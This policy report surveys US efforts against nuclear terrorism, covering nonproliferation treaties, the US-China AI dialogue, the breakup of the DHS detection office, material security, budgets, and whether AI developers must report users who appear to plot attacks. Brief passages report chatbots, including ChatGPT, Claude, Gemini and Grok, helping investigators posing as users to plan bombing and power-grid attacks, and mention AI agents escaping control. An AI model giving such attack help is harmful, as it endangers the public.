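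The treaty binds only governments. The closest equivalent for terrorists is UN Security Council Resolution 1540 of 2004, under which every country must outlaw terrorists' attempts to get nuclear weapons and must control exports of related goods and technology. The resolution leaves each government to decide whether its laws should cover AI developers.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civil nuclear material to check that countries don't divert it to weapons. Countries that accept its stricter inspection agreement, the Additional Protocol, must also declare certain research on enrichment, reprocessing and other parts of the fuel cycle. This duty applies whether or not the researchers use AI, but it gives the agency no authority over AI models or their developers.

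Treaty members could agree at one of their periodic review conferences, the latest of which was in 2026, that the treaty's promises cover help from AI. This would require consensus, which the 2015 and 2022 conferences failed to reach. At the 2022 conference, the United States, Britain and France made an AI-related promise that humans would keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but it applied to their existing weapons and did not help prevent others from getting them.

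The Trump administration would probably resist giving an international body power over AI models. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to take central control of AI. The administration is more interested in using AI to enforce treaties. DiNanno said ACN was working on Trump's idea of an AI system to verify the ban on biological weapons.

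### The dialogue with China

Washington has been more willing to discuss AI risks directly with Beijing. On 25 September 2026, after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced a US-China dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a separate channel for reporting incidents. China's foreign ministry confirmed both, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has been the main American spokesman for the dialogue, and it is unclear what part State's nuclear experts play. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that in November he described its aims as preventing misunderstandings, sharing good practice in testing advanced models, keeping human judgement in control and alerting each other to serious incidents; he did not list nuclear misuse.

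Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق* (2026) notes that the White House document also does not specify which agencies will run the incident channel or which incidents should trigger a call. Before the summit, Bessent had mentioned AI agents that escape control and cyberattacks by non-state groups.

In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution divided possible incidents into accidents during AI research and deliberate attacks that use AI. The second group could include a nuclear plot, but the article's only nuclear example is an incident affecting the command of existing weapons. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said the US and China would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on when to tell each other.

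Sharing test methods may be the most promising part for reducing nuclear risk. Chinese developers publish powerful open-weight models, which CAISI can examine only after release. If Chinese testers checked these models for nuclear risks beforehand, they could warn the developer in time to act. China has weapons scientists who can judge the models' answers, and it has its own interest in keeping nuclear weapons from others.

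Secrecy would limit what the US and Chinese governments could discuss, because telling Beijing that a model's answer was correct could reveal an American secret. They could more safely discuss how to organise the tests and whom to call if one goes badly.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should be involved in any military decision made with AI (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how this would work. Like the three allies' promise in 2022, the agreement concerns how governments use their own weapons.

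At the same summit, the two men and Vladimir Putin announced a separate dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that their joint statement set out no steps for managing nuclear risks. The United States and China are due to discuss AI in one forum and proliferation in another, and neither government has publicly put AI help with nuclear weapons on either agenda. Both forums could also be fragile, since China declined to continue nuclear arms control talks after a meeting in November 2023, citing American arms transfers to Taiwan.

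### What State owes the allies

NSPM-11 gives State one diplomatic task on foreign AI. The intelligence agencies must prioritise studying foreign AI technologies, uses and policies that threaten the United States. State must then develop a strategy for working with allies on those threats and, where appropriate, sharing the agencies' findings. The White House set deadlines of 90 or 120 days for several nearby tasks in the memorandum but none for this one, and it did not require State to publish the strategy.

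The public text does not mention nuclear misuse, but the task is broad enough to include it. If US intelligence found that a foreign open-weight model gave real help with a bomb, State could warn allies to watch for particular purchases or tighten security at their nuclear sites. Most allies could get only a general warning, because the Atomic Energy Act lets the government share Restricted Data only under special agreements, such as the one with Britain.

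## What did the Domestic Nuclear Detection Office do, and who does it now?

Public Law 115-387 of 21 December 2018 abolished the Domestic Nuclear Detection Office (DNDO) and moved its work to the Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction (CWMD) Office, which was also in the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). In April 2026 Congress broke up the CWMD Office and divided its programmes among seven parts of DHS.

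DNDO was meant to find nuclear and radiological material that was on its way into the United States or already inside, after diplomats, export officers and guards had failed to stop it. DHS still does this work, but no single office is now responsible for it.

### Planning a system that other agencies ran

President George W. Bush created DNDO by directive in April 2005. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, several agencies had bought radiation detectors or given them to foreign governments, each under its own programme. The new office, staffed partly by people on loan from other agencies, had to draw up one plan for all the agencies and develop better detectors. Congress wrote the office into law on 13 October 2006.

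Officials called the plan the global nuclear detection architecture. *Trump administration has gutted programs aimed at detecting weapons of mass destruction*, a July 2019 Los Angeles Times investigation, describes it as a layered network meant to run from overseas into American cities. A smuggler who got through one layer would still have to get through the next.

DNDO's duties are now in the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, which the 2018 law rewrote to cover the CWMD Office. The office is the government's "primary entity" for developing, buying and helping to deploy a domestic system that detects unauthorised nuclear devices and radioactive material. It also coordinates the detection work of federal, state, local and tribal governments, but the law leaves every other agency in control of its own staff, money and functions. DNDO could tell NNSA or the State Department about a gap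 in the plan but couldn't make either fill it. GAO, Congress's audit office, complained for years that the system had no overall strategic plan, and DNDO didn't issue one until December 2010.

### From foreign ports to city streets

The outermost layer is abroad, where NNSA installs detectors at ports, airports and border crossings and trains local officers to use them. GAO reported in 2012 that NNSA had finished work at 42 of the 100 seaports it had planned to equip, and had spent about $850 million on the programme. In 2007, Congress passed a law that required every container bound for the United States to be scanned before it left a foreign port, starting in 2012. Successive Homeland Security Secretaries have postponed the requirement, citing cost, delays to trade and the need for other governments to agree.

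Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the DHS agency that inspects people and goods, scans for radiation at the border. According to 2016 GAO figures quoted by the Los Angeles Times, CBP had 1,400 radiation portal monitors at land crossings, seaports, airports and mail facilities, and scanned almost all arriving cargo.

A portal monitor is a pair of tall panels on either side of a lane. Sensors measure the radiation coming from a truck as it drives slowly between them, and an alarm sounds if the reading is well above the normal background level. The panels emit no radiation, so they are safe for the driver.

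Most alarms have innocent causes. Ceramic tiles, granite, fertiliser and cat litter all contain small amounts of natural radioactive material, and a driver who has recently had certain medical treatments can set off an alarm too. The standard monitor detects radiation but does not identify the substance producing it. Officers therefore send the truck to a second inspection, where they locate the source, identify the substance with a handheld instrument, and compare it with the cargo documents. If they are still unsure, they can ask government scientists to look at the readings.

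These checks take up a lot of staff time. Suppose that 5,000 trucks pass through a port each day, one in 100 sets off an alarm, and a second inspection takes ten minutes. Officers would then spend more than eight hours a day on inspections that almost always find harmless cargo, such as tiles. As with the nuclear filter on Claude, people who have cleared hundreds of false alarms may stop expecting a real one.

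The innermost layer is in the cities. DNDO started the Securing the Cities programme in the New York area, and by mid-2018 the department had given five urban areas about $145 million in grants and training. The grants pay for training, exercises, planning, and detectors that police officers and firefighters wear or carry in vehicles and boats. Local police are more likely than federal specialists to come across a suspicious source because they are on the streets all day.

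Layers help most when they fail for different reasons. If a smuggler had to pass three layers and each independently had an even chance of catching him, he would get through all three one time in eight. These numbers are invented, since the government does not publish real detection rates. If the same weakness affected every layer, the second and third would add much less. Some plots would also meet only one layer. For example, someone who stole a radioactive source from an American hospital would not have to bring it across the border.

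### The detector that DHS cancelled

DNDO tried to reduce the number of second inspections by developing the Advanced Spectroscopic Portal. This monitor was supposed to identify the radioactive substance while the truck drove through, so that officers could let harmless cargo through. In July 2006 DHS announced contracts worth up to $1.2 billion with three companies.

GAO told Congress in 2007 that DNDO's test results for the new monitors were inflated, because DNDO had tried out almost all the test materials beforehand and let the manufacturers adjust their monitors to recognise them. Anthropic's test of its nuclear filter may have had a similar flaw. In 2009 GAO put the cost of a new monitor at about $822,000, against $308,000 for the existing kind, and judged the improvement marginal.

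Congress had barred DHS from buying the monitors in quantity until the Secretary certified that they were significantly better in practice. No Secretary ever did, and the department abandoned the programme in 2011 after spending more than $200 million. The condition saved most of the $1.2 billion, but DNDO had worked for much of its first six years on a machine it never deployed at the border.

### The cutbacks reported in 2019

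DHS had already combined DNDO with its Office of Health Affairs in December 2017, a year before Congress wrote the merger into law. James McDonnell, who had led DNDO, became head of the new CWMD Office. According to the Los Angeles Times, he cut back much of the work he had inherited:

- A "red team" that had tested local and federal defences with dozens of drills and assessments a year was among the programmes he gutted.
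- Another unit had helped lead up to 20 exercises a year with state and local authorities, but took part in fewer than ten in 2018.
- The division that worked with foreign governments and the International Atomic Energy Agency on smuggling closed.
- Officials stopped updating the department's assessment of chemical, biological and nuclear risks, which was more than two years overdue.
- More than 100 scientists and policy experts on nuclear and radiological threats left or moved to jobs outside their field.

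The office also left $162.2 million unspent, about 40 per cent of its funding from Congress for the year. Its staff morale had ranked 11th among comparable federal offices in 2014, when it was still DNDO, but had fallen to last place, at 415th.

Much of this came from more than 30 current and former employees and contractors, many of them anonymous and some clearly unhappy with McDonnell. DHS replied that it had restructured some programmes to address threats better and remove duplication. But the newspaper also had internal documents, and GAO had independently found a similar problem with Securing the Cities. McDonnell wanted the FBI and NNSA to take over more of the programme, but GAO found that neither intended to, and DHS had done no analysis to justify the change. GAO also found that DHS collected too little information to know whether cities were spending the money as intended.

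The Democratic and Republican leaders of the House and Senate homeland security committees asked DHS to explain the cuts, as HSToday's *Bipartisan, Bicameral Homeland Security Committee Leaders Press DHS on Reported Changes* describes. Gary Rasicot, a later acting head of the office, conceded part of the criticism. Defense Daily's *After Lapse, DHS Office Renewing Focus On Nuke Detection Architecture* reports that the office had lost its focus on assessing nuclear and radiological risks, and that he was restoring that work and wanted to expand it.

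Some programmes did recover. DHS's *CWMD 2025 Statistics* reports that Securing the Cities operated in 14 urban areas with more than 675 partner organisations. Mobile teams that lend detectors and staff for large events went out 132 times in 2025, compared with at least 70 times a year before McDonnell's changes. The office also trained more than 3,000 emergency workers using real radioactive and other hazardous materials. These figures measure the office's activity but not how likely its partners were to find a smuggled source.

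### The 2024 report on AI

The CWMD Office wrote DHS's main public study of how AI might help people make CBRN weapons. Biden had asked for the study in Executive Order 14110. DHS delivered it in April 2024 and published it later.

The study found that AI could make it easier for people at every skill level to plan and carry out an attack. It warned that wider use of AI tools could make gaps in existing US rules on biological and chemical security more dangerous, including through accidents in legitimate research. It recommended common guidelines for evaluating models, closer contact between government, AI developers and scientists, and cooperation with other countries. It also found that AI could help governments detect and respond to attacks.

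Most of this concerned biology and chemistry, as Biden had requested. The general finding about skill levels applies less well to nuclear and radiological weapons, where the main obstacle is getting the material.

The recommendations were not binding, and Trump rescinded the executive order that prompted the study nine months later. NSM-25 and the 2025 Action Plan both adopted the idea of evaluating models but chose agencies other than DHS to lead the work. DHS does not appear to have published which recommendations it carried out itself. The 2018 law requires the Secretary to report to Congress every year on the department's CBRN activities, and that report could include an update on the AI work.

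### How Congress split up the CWMD Office

The CWMD Office had been at risk for years. The 2018 law authorised it only until 21 December 2023. Government Executive's *Biden administration pleads for WMD office’s salvation* (2023) reports that the office had an annual budget of about $400 million and hundreds of its employees faced losing their jobs. Congress extended the deadline to 3 February 2024 in a stopgap funding law, and the House then voted 394–0 for a longer renewal, according to Government Executive's *House moves to save DHS office, and hundreds of jobs, from elimination* (2023). The Senate did not complete the renewal, and the office survived on short extensions.

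The second Trump administration wanted to close the office. David Richardson, a former Marine officer, told NPR that he led the effort to cut it before he moved to the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) in May 2025 (*Inside the failed mission to eliminate FEMA*, 2026). The administration's fiscal 2026 budget then proposed to dismantle the office.

DHS needed Congress's agreement to do this, because its annual funding laws otherwise bar it from using a general reorganisation power in the Homeland Security Act. Painter's *Department of Homeland Security Appropriations* (2026) explains that section 513 of the fiscal 2026 funding law, enacted on 30 April 2026, gave that permission. The section also gave legal force to detailed instructions on where to move each programme. The Congressional Research Service's *DHS Budget Request Analysis* (2026) lists where each programme goes.

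| Work | Who has it now | Fiscal 2026 funding |
|---|---|---|
| Assessing CBRN risks, planning the detection system and monitoring for biological threats | Office of the Secretary | $57 million |
| Buying large detection systems | CBP | $36 million |
| Supporting the portal monitors | CBP | $4 million |
| Buying portable detectors | CBP and the Coast Guard ($2 million each); the Transportation Security Administration and the Secret Service ($1 million each) | $6 million |
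| Securing the Cities | FEMA | $34 million |
| Training, exercises and readiness | FEMA | $20 million |
| Support for operations | FEMA | $79 million |
| Biological support | FEMA | $84 million |
| Research on detection, and technical forensics | Science and Technology Directorate | $54 million |

The amounts add up to about $374 million, roughly 9 per cent less than the $409 million for the whole office in fiscal 2025. Securing the Cities gets an average of about $2.4 million per area if FEMA keeps all 14.

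Some of the moves are sensible. CBP already ran the portal monitors, so it now buys the machines its officers use. FEMA already trained emergency workers and gave grants to cities. Coyle (2026) makes both points in *DHS CWMD Office to Close*, but thinks the change as a whole will weaken the work.

FEMA may have trouble running the city grants. NPR reports that the agency's disaster recovery staff are short-handed and struggling to pay out long-delayed money, though other staff may handle these grants. The funding law gives the cities some protection by requiring FEMA to warn Congress ten days before it pauses a grant or training in the account that now includes Securing the Cities. Congress could then object before a pause begins, which it could not easily do in 2019.

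### Will the programmes move again?

The administration has since proposed, in its fiscal 2027 budget, putting most of the programmes in a new office within CISA, the part of DHS that protects computer networks and critical infrastructure. The new office would plan the detection system, analyse threats, award grants, and do research and testing. CBP would still buy the large detection systems, and each agency would buy its own portable ones.

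The administration sent this budget request to Congress on 3 April, 27 days before the new law passed, so the request was not a response to the law. The administration may still want the change. If Congress agrees, the programmes will move for the second time in about a year, and some of the remaining experts may leave rather than move again.

The CISA plan would restore something close to a single office, which would make it easier to plan across the layers. CISA also helps measure the hacking skills of AI models under Executive Order 14409, so the same agency would deal with one of the main AI threats to nuclear sites and with the search for stolen material. But the budget request for CISA as a whole is $118 million less than Congress gave it for 2026, despite the extra work.

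### Who is in charge?

Title 6 calls for an Assistant Secretary, appointed by the President, to be the Secretary's principal adviser on weapons of mass destruction, but nobody in DHS now holds that job. Coyle reports that a civil service coordinator has taken over instead, and DHS does not appear to have announced the coordinator's name. He expects the work to lose influence because an official of that rank will find it harder to get the attention of the Secretary or agency heads.

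Each agency now has its own priorities for spending the money. CBP will want detectors that keep trucks moving, while the Secret Service will want ones that suit its protective work. Someone still has to coordinate them so that two agencies don't cover the same route while another is left uncovered. That planning work went to the Secretary's office, which at least sits above the agencies. The old office's record is a reason not to exaggerate its loss, since it let its risk assessment lapse under the Assistant Secretary who led it in 2019.

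The permanent text of the law authorizing the office still has the original five-year end date, which passed in December 2023, and Congress kept the office going with temporary measures. In February 2026 Representative Andy Ogles introduced the *Preserving Counterterrorism Capabilities Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026) to replace the old date. congress.wiki's *Preserving Counterterrorism Capabilities Act of 2026* (2026) says the new date would have been 28 February 2027 and records no progress after the bill's introduction. Coyle wants Congress to rewrite the section to match the new arrangement and set out what the department should achieve.

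The gap probably does not stop anyone from looking for nuclear material. The Homeland Security Act gives the department's functions to the Secretary, who can delegate them, and CBP has its own long-standing powers to search cargo. But the law still assigns the specific duty to coordinate the government's detection work to an office that has been dismantled. If the work falls behind, Congress will find it harder to hold a particular official responsible.

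Budget records can give the impression that the CWMD Office, or even DNDO, is still running. In April 2026, during a gap in the department's funding, the Office of Management and Budget (2026) released $6.46 million to the CWMD Office, labelled as staff pay. In June, the Office of Management and Budget (2026) approved a spending document for an account still called "Federal Assistance, DNDO", with a line for Securing the Cities. Every amount in the document is zero because the money had moved to FEMA.

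### What detection can do about an AI-assisted plot

Detection, like export licensing, works the same way however a plotter got his knowledge, because a portal monitor responds only to radiation. It still applies if the plotter used an open-weight model with the safeguards removed, and it doesn't need updating each time a developer releases a better model.

AI could still help a smuggler with the parts of the system that depend on people. An officer deciding whether an alarm is innocent relies partly on documents. A model can make a false document more convincing, but it can't change the radiation that set off the alarm. Officers can limit the risk by confirming a shipper's licence with the regulator instead of trusting the paperwork.

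Detection has limits unrelated to AI. No detector can find every amount of material in every setting, and the government can't put one on every road. By the time an alarm sounds at an American port, somebody has already lost control of the material, and if one sounds in a city, the material may be close to its target. Detectors do little against sabotage of a nuclear plant, and they can help against a stolen source only if it passes one before the attack.

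There is also little public evidence of how well the system works. There appears to be no published case of an American portal monitor detecting a nuclear weapon or the material for one, and smugglers may never have tried to bring either through a port. The monitors may have deterred some smugglers, but nobody can count how many.

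## Who guards the material and who responds to a suspected plot?

NNSA and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) try to stop people from stealing dangerous material from reactors, storage sites, hospitals and factories. If somebody starts a plot, the FBI leads the response and can call on NNSA's scientists, the intelligence agencies and the military.

### Weapons-usable uranium and plutonium

Armed guards protect the government's stocks, and the NRC requires them at the few civil plants that hold weapons-usable material. NNSA also tries to reduce the number of places worldwide that need such guards. Many research reactors and makers of medical isotopes once used highly enriched uranium, which can be used in a weapon. NNSA helps them switch to uranium enriched to less than 20 per cent, then removes or dilutes the old material.

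By September 2025, NNSA had converted 111 of these sites or confirmed that they had closed, according to the Department of Energy's 2027 budget request. In April 2026, NNSA removed highly enriched uranium from Venezuela (Department of Energy, 2026). For 2027, it plans to remove 15 kilograms of weapons-usable material from partner countries or confirm its disposal. That is a small amount by industrial standards, but well above the threshold for the strictest protection under international rules. NNSA will also send Norway a mobile system to dilute its remaining highly enriched uranium.

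The programme's largest single shipment brought 1.7 tonnes of uranium from Japan in March 2026. The uranium was enriched to less than 20 per cent, so the shipment did more to supply reactor fuel than to keep weapons material from terrorists, although NNSA called it "a huge nonproliferation win".

NNSA had been preparing surplus weapons plutonium for burial by diluting it, which makes it hard to recover. In May 2025, Trump ordered a halt, except where DOE has legal obligations to South Carolina. DOE has identified 19.7 tonnes that companies could use as reactor fuel instead. That plutonium will stay usable in weapons until a reactor burns it, and more sites and shipments will need guards in the meantime.

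### Radioactive sources in hospitals and industry

NNSA deals with the dirty bomb risk in a similar way, by replacing strong radioactive sources with machines that contain no radioactive material. Blood banks long used radioactive cesium to treat blood before transfusions, and X-ray machines can do the same job. Congress set a deadline of the end of 2027 for eliminating the cesium devices. NNSA had eliminated 389 of 436 by 31 December 2025. Owners take part voluntarily, so the owners of the last 47 may be the hardest to persuade.

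South Carolina became the 13th state with no high-risk cesium left, and NNSA has announced the same for North Dakota and Vermont. For 2027, the agency plans to remove 700 unwanted sources, 600 of them in the United States, and to replace or eliminate 70 devices.

Cobalt is harder to replace. Companies use it to sterilise medical products in bulk, and DOE wants to show at three American plants that electron beams can do this work. Where a source cannot be replaced, NNSA advises its owner on security and trains the local police to respond to a theft. It has also developed a tracking system for sources transported by road and brings together the firms that carry them (NNSA's *DNN Sentinel* describes both).

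### Who licenses the sources

The Atomic Energy Act lets a state take over most of the NRC's licensing of radioactive material by agreement, and about 40 states have done so. These states issue most of the licences, while the NRC still licenses reactors, federal users and users in the remaining states.

A 2013 NRC rule, matched by state rules, requires owners of the most dangerous sources to check the backgrounds of employees who can reach a source alone, monitor for intruders and plan a response with local police. Owners also report sales and transfers to a national tracking system.

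In 2022 GAO reported weaknesses in how these controls checked buyers' licences and wanted immediate action. The Commission replied that it would deal with the problem by changing its rules, a slower process it had already begun. The planned changes would make sellers confirm more licences directly with the regulator that issued them.

That work has had to compete with a much larger rewrite. In May 2025 Trump gave the Commission 18 months to overhaul its regulations, mainly to speed up reactor approvals, and told it to reduce burdens in its reactor security rules. In June he dismissed one of its five commissioners. Lighter security rules might make new reactors cheaper, but nuclear security experts rank sabotage of a facility as one of the two gravest outcomes, so any saving on guards and barriers needs careful justification.

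### Must a developer report a suspicious user?

If a filter like the one on Claude flags somebody who appears to want a nuclear weapon, and a reviewer at the company agrees, no federal law appears to require the company to tell the government. Congress requires online services to report child sexual abuse material that they find, but it has passed no equivalent for weapons plots. Concealing a known felony is a crime, but courts generally require an active step to hide it, beyond staying silent.

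California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. They must tell an authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent danger to life. But the law's definition mainly covers stolen model weights, models that escape control, and harm that has already happened, so it probably would not include a user in the early stages of a plot.

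Federal law lets a company report a suspected plot voluntarily. The Stored Communications Act restricts what online services may give the government without a warrant or similar order, but it makes an exception for emergencies that threaten death or serious injury. Courts have not settled whether the Act covers chatbots.

The companies' policies similarly allow them to report a threat but don't commit them to doing so. OpenAI said in August 2025 that a small team reviews conversations about harming others and may refer a case to the police if it finds an imminent threat of serious physical harm. Google's policy on government requests allows disclosure that could prevent a death or serious injury, and Anthropic's privacy policy allows disclosure to protect people's safety.

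OpenAI's threshold for reporting users to the police has already failed once. In June 2025 the company banned a Canadian user over conversations about violence but did not tell the police, because it saw no imminent threat. In February 2026 the user carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI then told the Canadian government that it had loosened its criteria and would now report such a user.

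An imminence test works even less well for nuclear plots than for shootings. Somebody trying to get weapons material may need years, and for most of that time there is no date, target or device. If a company waits until the danger is immediate, the plotter may have switched to another model long before, but reporting everyone who asks worrying questions will send the FBI many reports about students and novelists. A company could reduce the problem by agreeing with the FBI in advance on which nuclear warning signs justify a report, but neither Anthropic nor NNSA appears to have said whether such an agreement exists for their filter.

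Congress could impose a reporting duty modelled on the child abuse law, which requires services to report what they find but not to search for it. Companies would no longer decide for themselves whether to report, a decision OpenAI got wrong. But they would have a reason to monitor less, since they would only have to report what they found. Requiring them to search chats would raise a constitutional problem, because a court might then treat them as part of the government, which generally needs a warrant.

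### What the public cases show

Developers do report users to the FBI, and police can act within days of an FBI alert. 444's *Elfogták a Budapesten élő külföldi nőt, aki mesterséges intelligenciával chatelt* (2026), from the Hungarian news site, describes how an AI company told the FBI about a user who seemed to be planning a murder. The FBI alerted Hungarian police on 8 November, and four days later they arrested a 22-year-old woman in Budapest. She said she had been drunk and did not mean it, and prosecutors decided to release her. Two months earlier, a similar report had led police to a 16-year-old boy in Győr, according to 444's *Az FBI szólt a magyar rendőrségnek* (2026). In the United States, a former Goldman Sachs analyst received eight years of probation after OpenAI reported his threats against an ex-girlfriend, according to IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Analyst Sentenced After OpenAI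 Reported His ChatGPT Plans* (2026).

No nuclear or radiological case involving a chatbot appears to have become public. The New Republic's *How AI Chatbots Are Supercharging Digital Radicalization* cites at least five cases worldwide in which extremists consulted chatbots before an attack, none of which it describes as nuclear. One was probably the January 2025 explosion outside a Las Vegas hotel, which involved a conventional explosive. MS NOW's *New Year’s incidents highlight the rise of AI-enabled terror* quotes the local sheriff as saying it was the first American case he knew of in which ChatGPT helped somebody build a device. The FBI could be investigating a nuclear case in secret, and a company that quietly closes an account leaves no public record.

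Companies also can't count on their models to refuse. Meyer (2026), in *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks*, reports that federal investigators posing as ordinary users got help from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in scenarios involving a bombing and an attack on the electrical grid. These scenarios don't measure nuclear safeguards, but they suggest that someone at the company needs to notice dangerous users when the model fails to refuse them.

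### Who leads once the FBI knows

The lead passes between agencies as a plot develops.

| Step | Who leads | Main authority |
|---|---|---|
| Report a user | The developer, if it chooses to | Stored Communications Act permits it in an emergency |
| Investigate inside the United States | FBI | Atomic Energy Act; federal terrorism statutes |
| Look for foreign links | Intelligence agencies, coordinated by the director of national intelligence | National Security Act of 1947; Executive Order 12333 |
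| Search for a device and assess it | NNSA, in support of the FBI | Atomic Energy Act; presidential directives |
| Disable the device | FBI, with NNSA and, if needed, the military | Terrorism statutes; an exception to the limits on military policing |
| Trace the material | NNSA for the science, FBI for the criminal evidence | Presidential memorandum of 2021; terrorism statutes |
| Help the public after a release | State and local governments, with FEMA coordinating federal help | Homeland Security Act; Stafford Act |

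Abroad, the host government leads and the State Department coordinates American help.

The FBI set up its Weapons of Mass Destruction Directorate in 2006 to bring together its work on these weapons. Each field office has a coordinator who knows the local laboratories, hospitals and emergency services. A report from an AI company would probably reach both the directorate and counterterrorism agents.

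The first job is to decide whether the threat is credible. Livermore has had a programme for assessing nuclear threats since 1977, and its specialists could assess the user's conversations much as they would a threatening letter. The FBI would normally need a warrant for the rest of the account. It can act before the suspect obtains any material, because attempts and conspiracies are also crimes. A 2004 law sets a minimum sentence of 25 years in prison for attempting to make a dirty bomb.

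The FBI has used that law against a man who never had a working weapon. In 2012 Glendon Crawford, a mechanic in New York State, sought backers for a machine to kill people with radiation. Some of those he approached told the authorities. Undercover FBI agents then supplied a device that they had made harmless, and a jury convicted him in 2015. A plotter who can get help from a chatbot has less need to approach people who might report him, so the chatbot developer's decision to report becomes more important.

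Nearly a quarter of FBI agents had been assigned to immigration enforcement, according to figures Senator Mark Warner released in October 2025. There appears to be no public count of how many came from the FBI's Weapons of Mass Destruction Directorate, so the effect on nuclear cases is unknown.

### Looking for foreign links

The intelligence agencies would try to find out whether a foreign government or group was helping the suspect. The CIA recruits sources abroad, the NSA intercepts communications, and DOE's intelligence office can judge whether the technical details make sense. The CIA has no police powers, so the FBI remains responsible for arrests and evidence.

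In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, announced that she would cut her office's staff by more than 40 per cent. She also planned to break up its National Counterproliferation and Biosecurity Center, which coordinated the agencies' work on these weapons, and move its functions elsewhere in the office. The agencies that collect the intelligence are separate and kept their own programmes. The centre's job was to combine a clue from the CIA with one from DOE, and the risk is that nobody will now do this. A smaller office still could if it keeps the right specialists, but it has published too little for outsiders to tell.

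### Searching for a device

NNSA's Nuclear Emergency Support Team (NEST) grew out of an extortion threat against Boston in 1974. Most of its members are scientists and engineers who have regular jobs at the laboratories and deploy when needed. They can search for radiation from the air, from vehicles or on foot. If they find a suspicious object, colleagues at the laboratories help them work out what it contains and what might happen if somebody moves it. NEST also covers large public events. Legis1, citing the NNSA administrator's testimony, lists the 2026 World Cup among them.

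The government has moved the first response closer to likely targets. Under the Capability Forward initiative, NNSA trains and equips regional FBI teams to secure and disable a device, because national specialists could take too long to arrive. DOE wants to extend this training to every FBI field office.

The Pentagon supplies bomb disposal experts and other specialised units. Federal law normally keeps soldiers out of police work, but Congress made an exception for crimes involving nuclear material. If the Attorney General and the Defense Secretary jointly find that an emergency exists and civilian police cannot handle it, troops may help with searches and arrests. Outside emergencies, the Pentagon mainly works on prevention abroad. NNSA says the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency helped it remove a cobalt source from Guatemala in August 2026.

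NEST postponed some of its training in fiscal 2026. DOE asked for money to catch up and expects to restore "full response readiness" around spring 2027. DOE does not explain the postponement in its request. A government shutdown sent most of NNSA's federal staff home in the same fiscal year.

### Tracing the material

If police seize nuclear material, scientists can compare its make-up with samples and records of known material to narrow down where it was produced. The National Nuclear Materials Archive keeps samples for this purpose. After an explosion, teams would collect debris and try to reconstruct the device's design.

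DOE argues that this work deters governments from giving material to terrorists, because they would expect the United States to trace it. The argument is strongest for a government that has something to lose and whose material American scientists can recognise. It is weaker for stolen material, since the analysis may show where the material was made but not who stole it. In an AI-assisted plot, the suspect's chat records might reveal more about who was involved than the material would.

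### Less money for prevention, more for response

DOE's request for fiscal 2027 would shift spending from protecting material towards responding to threats.

| Programme | 2026 funding | 2027 request | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing, diluting and managing uranium and plutonium | $328 million | $266 million | −19% |
| Radiological security | $258 million | $193 million | −25% |
| Security at foreign nuclear sites | $86 million | $61 million | −29% |
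| Countering nuclear smuggling abroad | $181 million | $136 million | −25% |
| Counterterrorism, including NEST, forensics and AI testing | $498 million | $651 million | +31% |

The first cut is less serious than it looks. It falls mainly on plutonium work, part of which is moving to the weapons programme, and the budget for removing material from other countries would rise by 83 per cent.

The cuts to radiological security and foreign sites are harder to dismiss. DOE says that Congress gave both programmes more than DOE requested for 2026, and that the extra money will pay for projects in 2027. That explains one year, but DOE projects no more than $209 million a year for radiological security through 2031, below the $246 million it had in 2025.

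The anti-smuggling budget pays for foreign police work as well as detectors. DOE says most seizures of nuclear and radioactive material come from targeted operations and police investigations away from official border crossings. It has therefore shifted towards helping investigators, whose equipment typically costs a fifth as much as the large monitors it used to install. It also wants foreign partners to take over the running costs sooner. This could allow a smaller budget to cover more work, if the partners can afford those costs.

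Preventing nuclear terrorism competes with nuclear deterrence for money, although Williams (2026), the NNSA administrator, told the House in April that the two do not compete. The Congressional Research Service lists cuts to the nonproliferation budget and staff among the issues facing Congress. The increase for NEST is also uncertain. The Congressional Research Service reports that the House Appropriations Committee's bill would give NNSA as a whole 17 per cent less than the agency requested.
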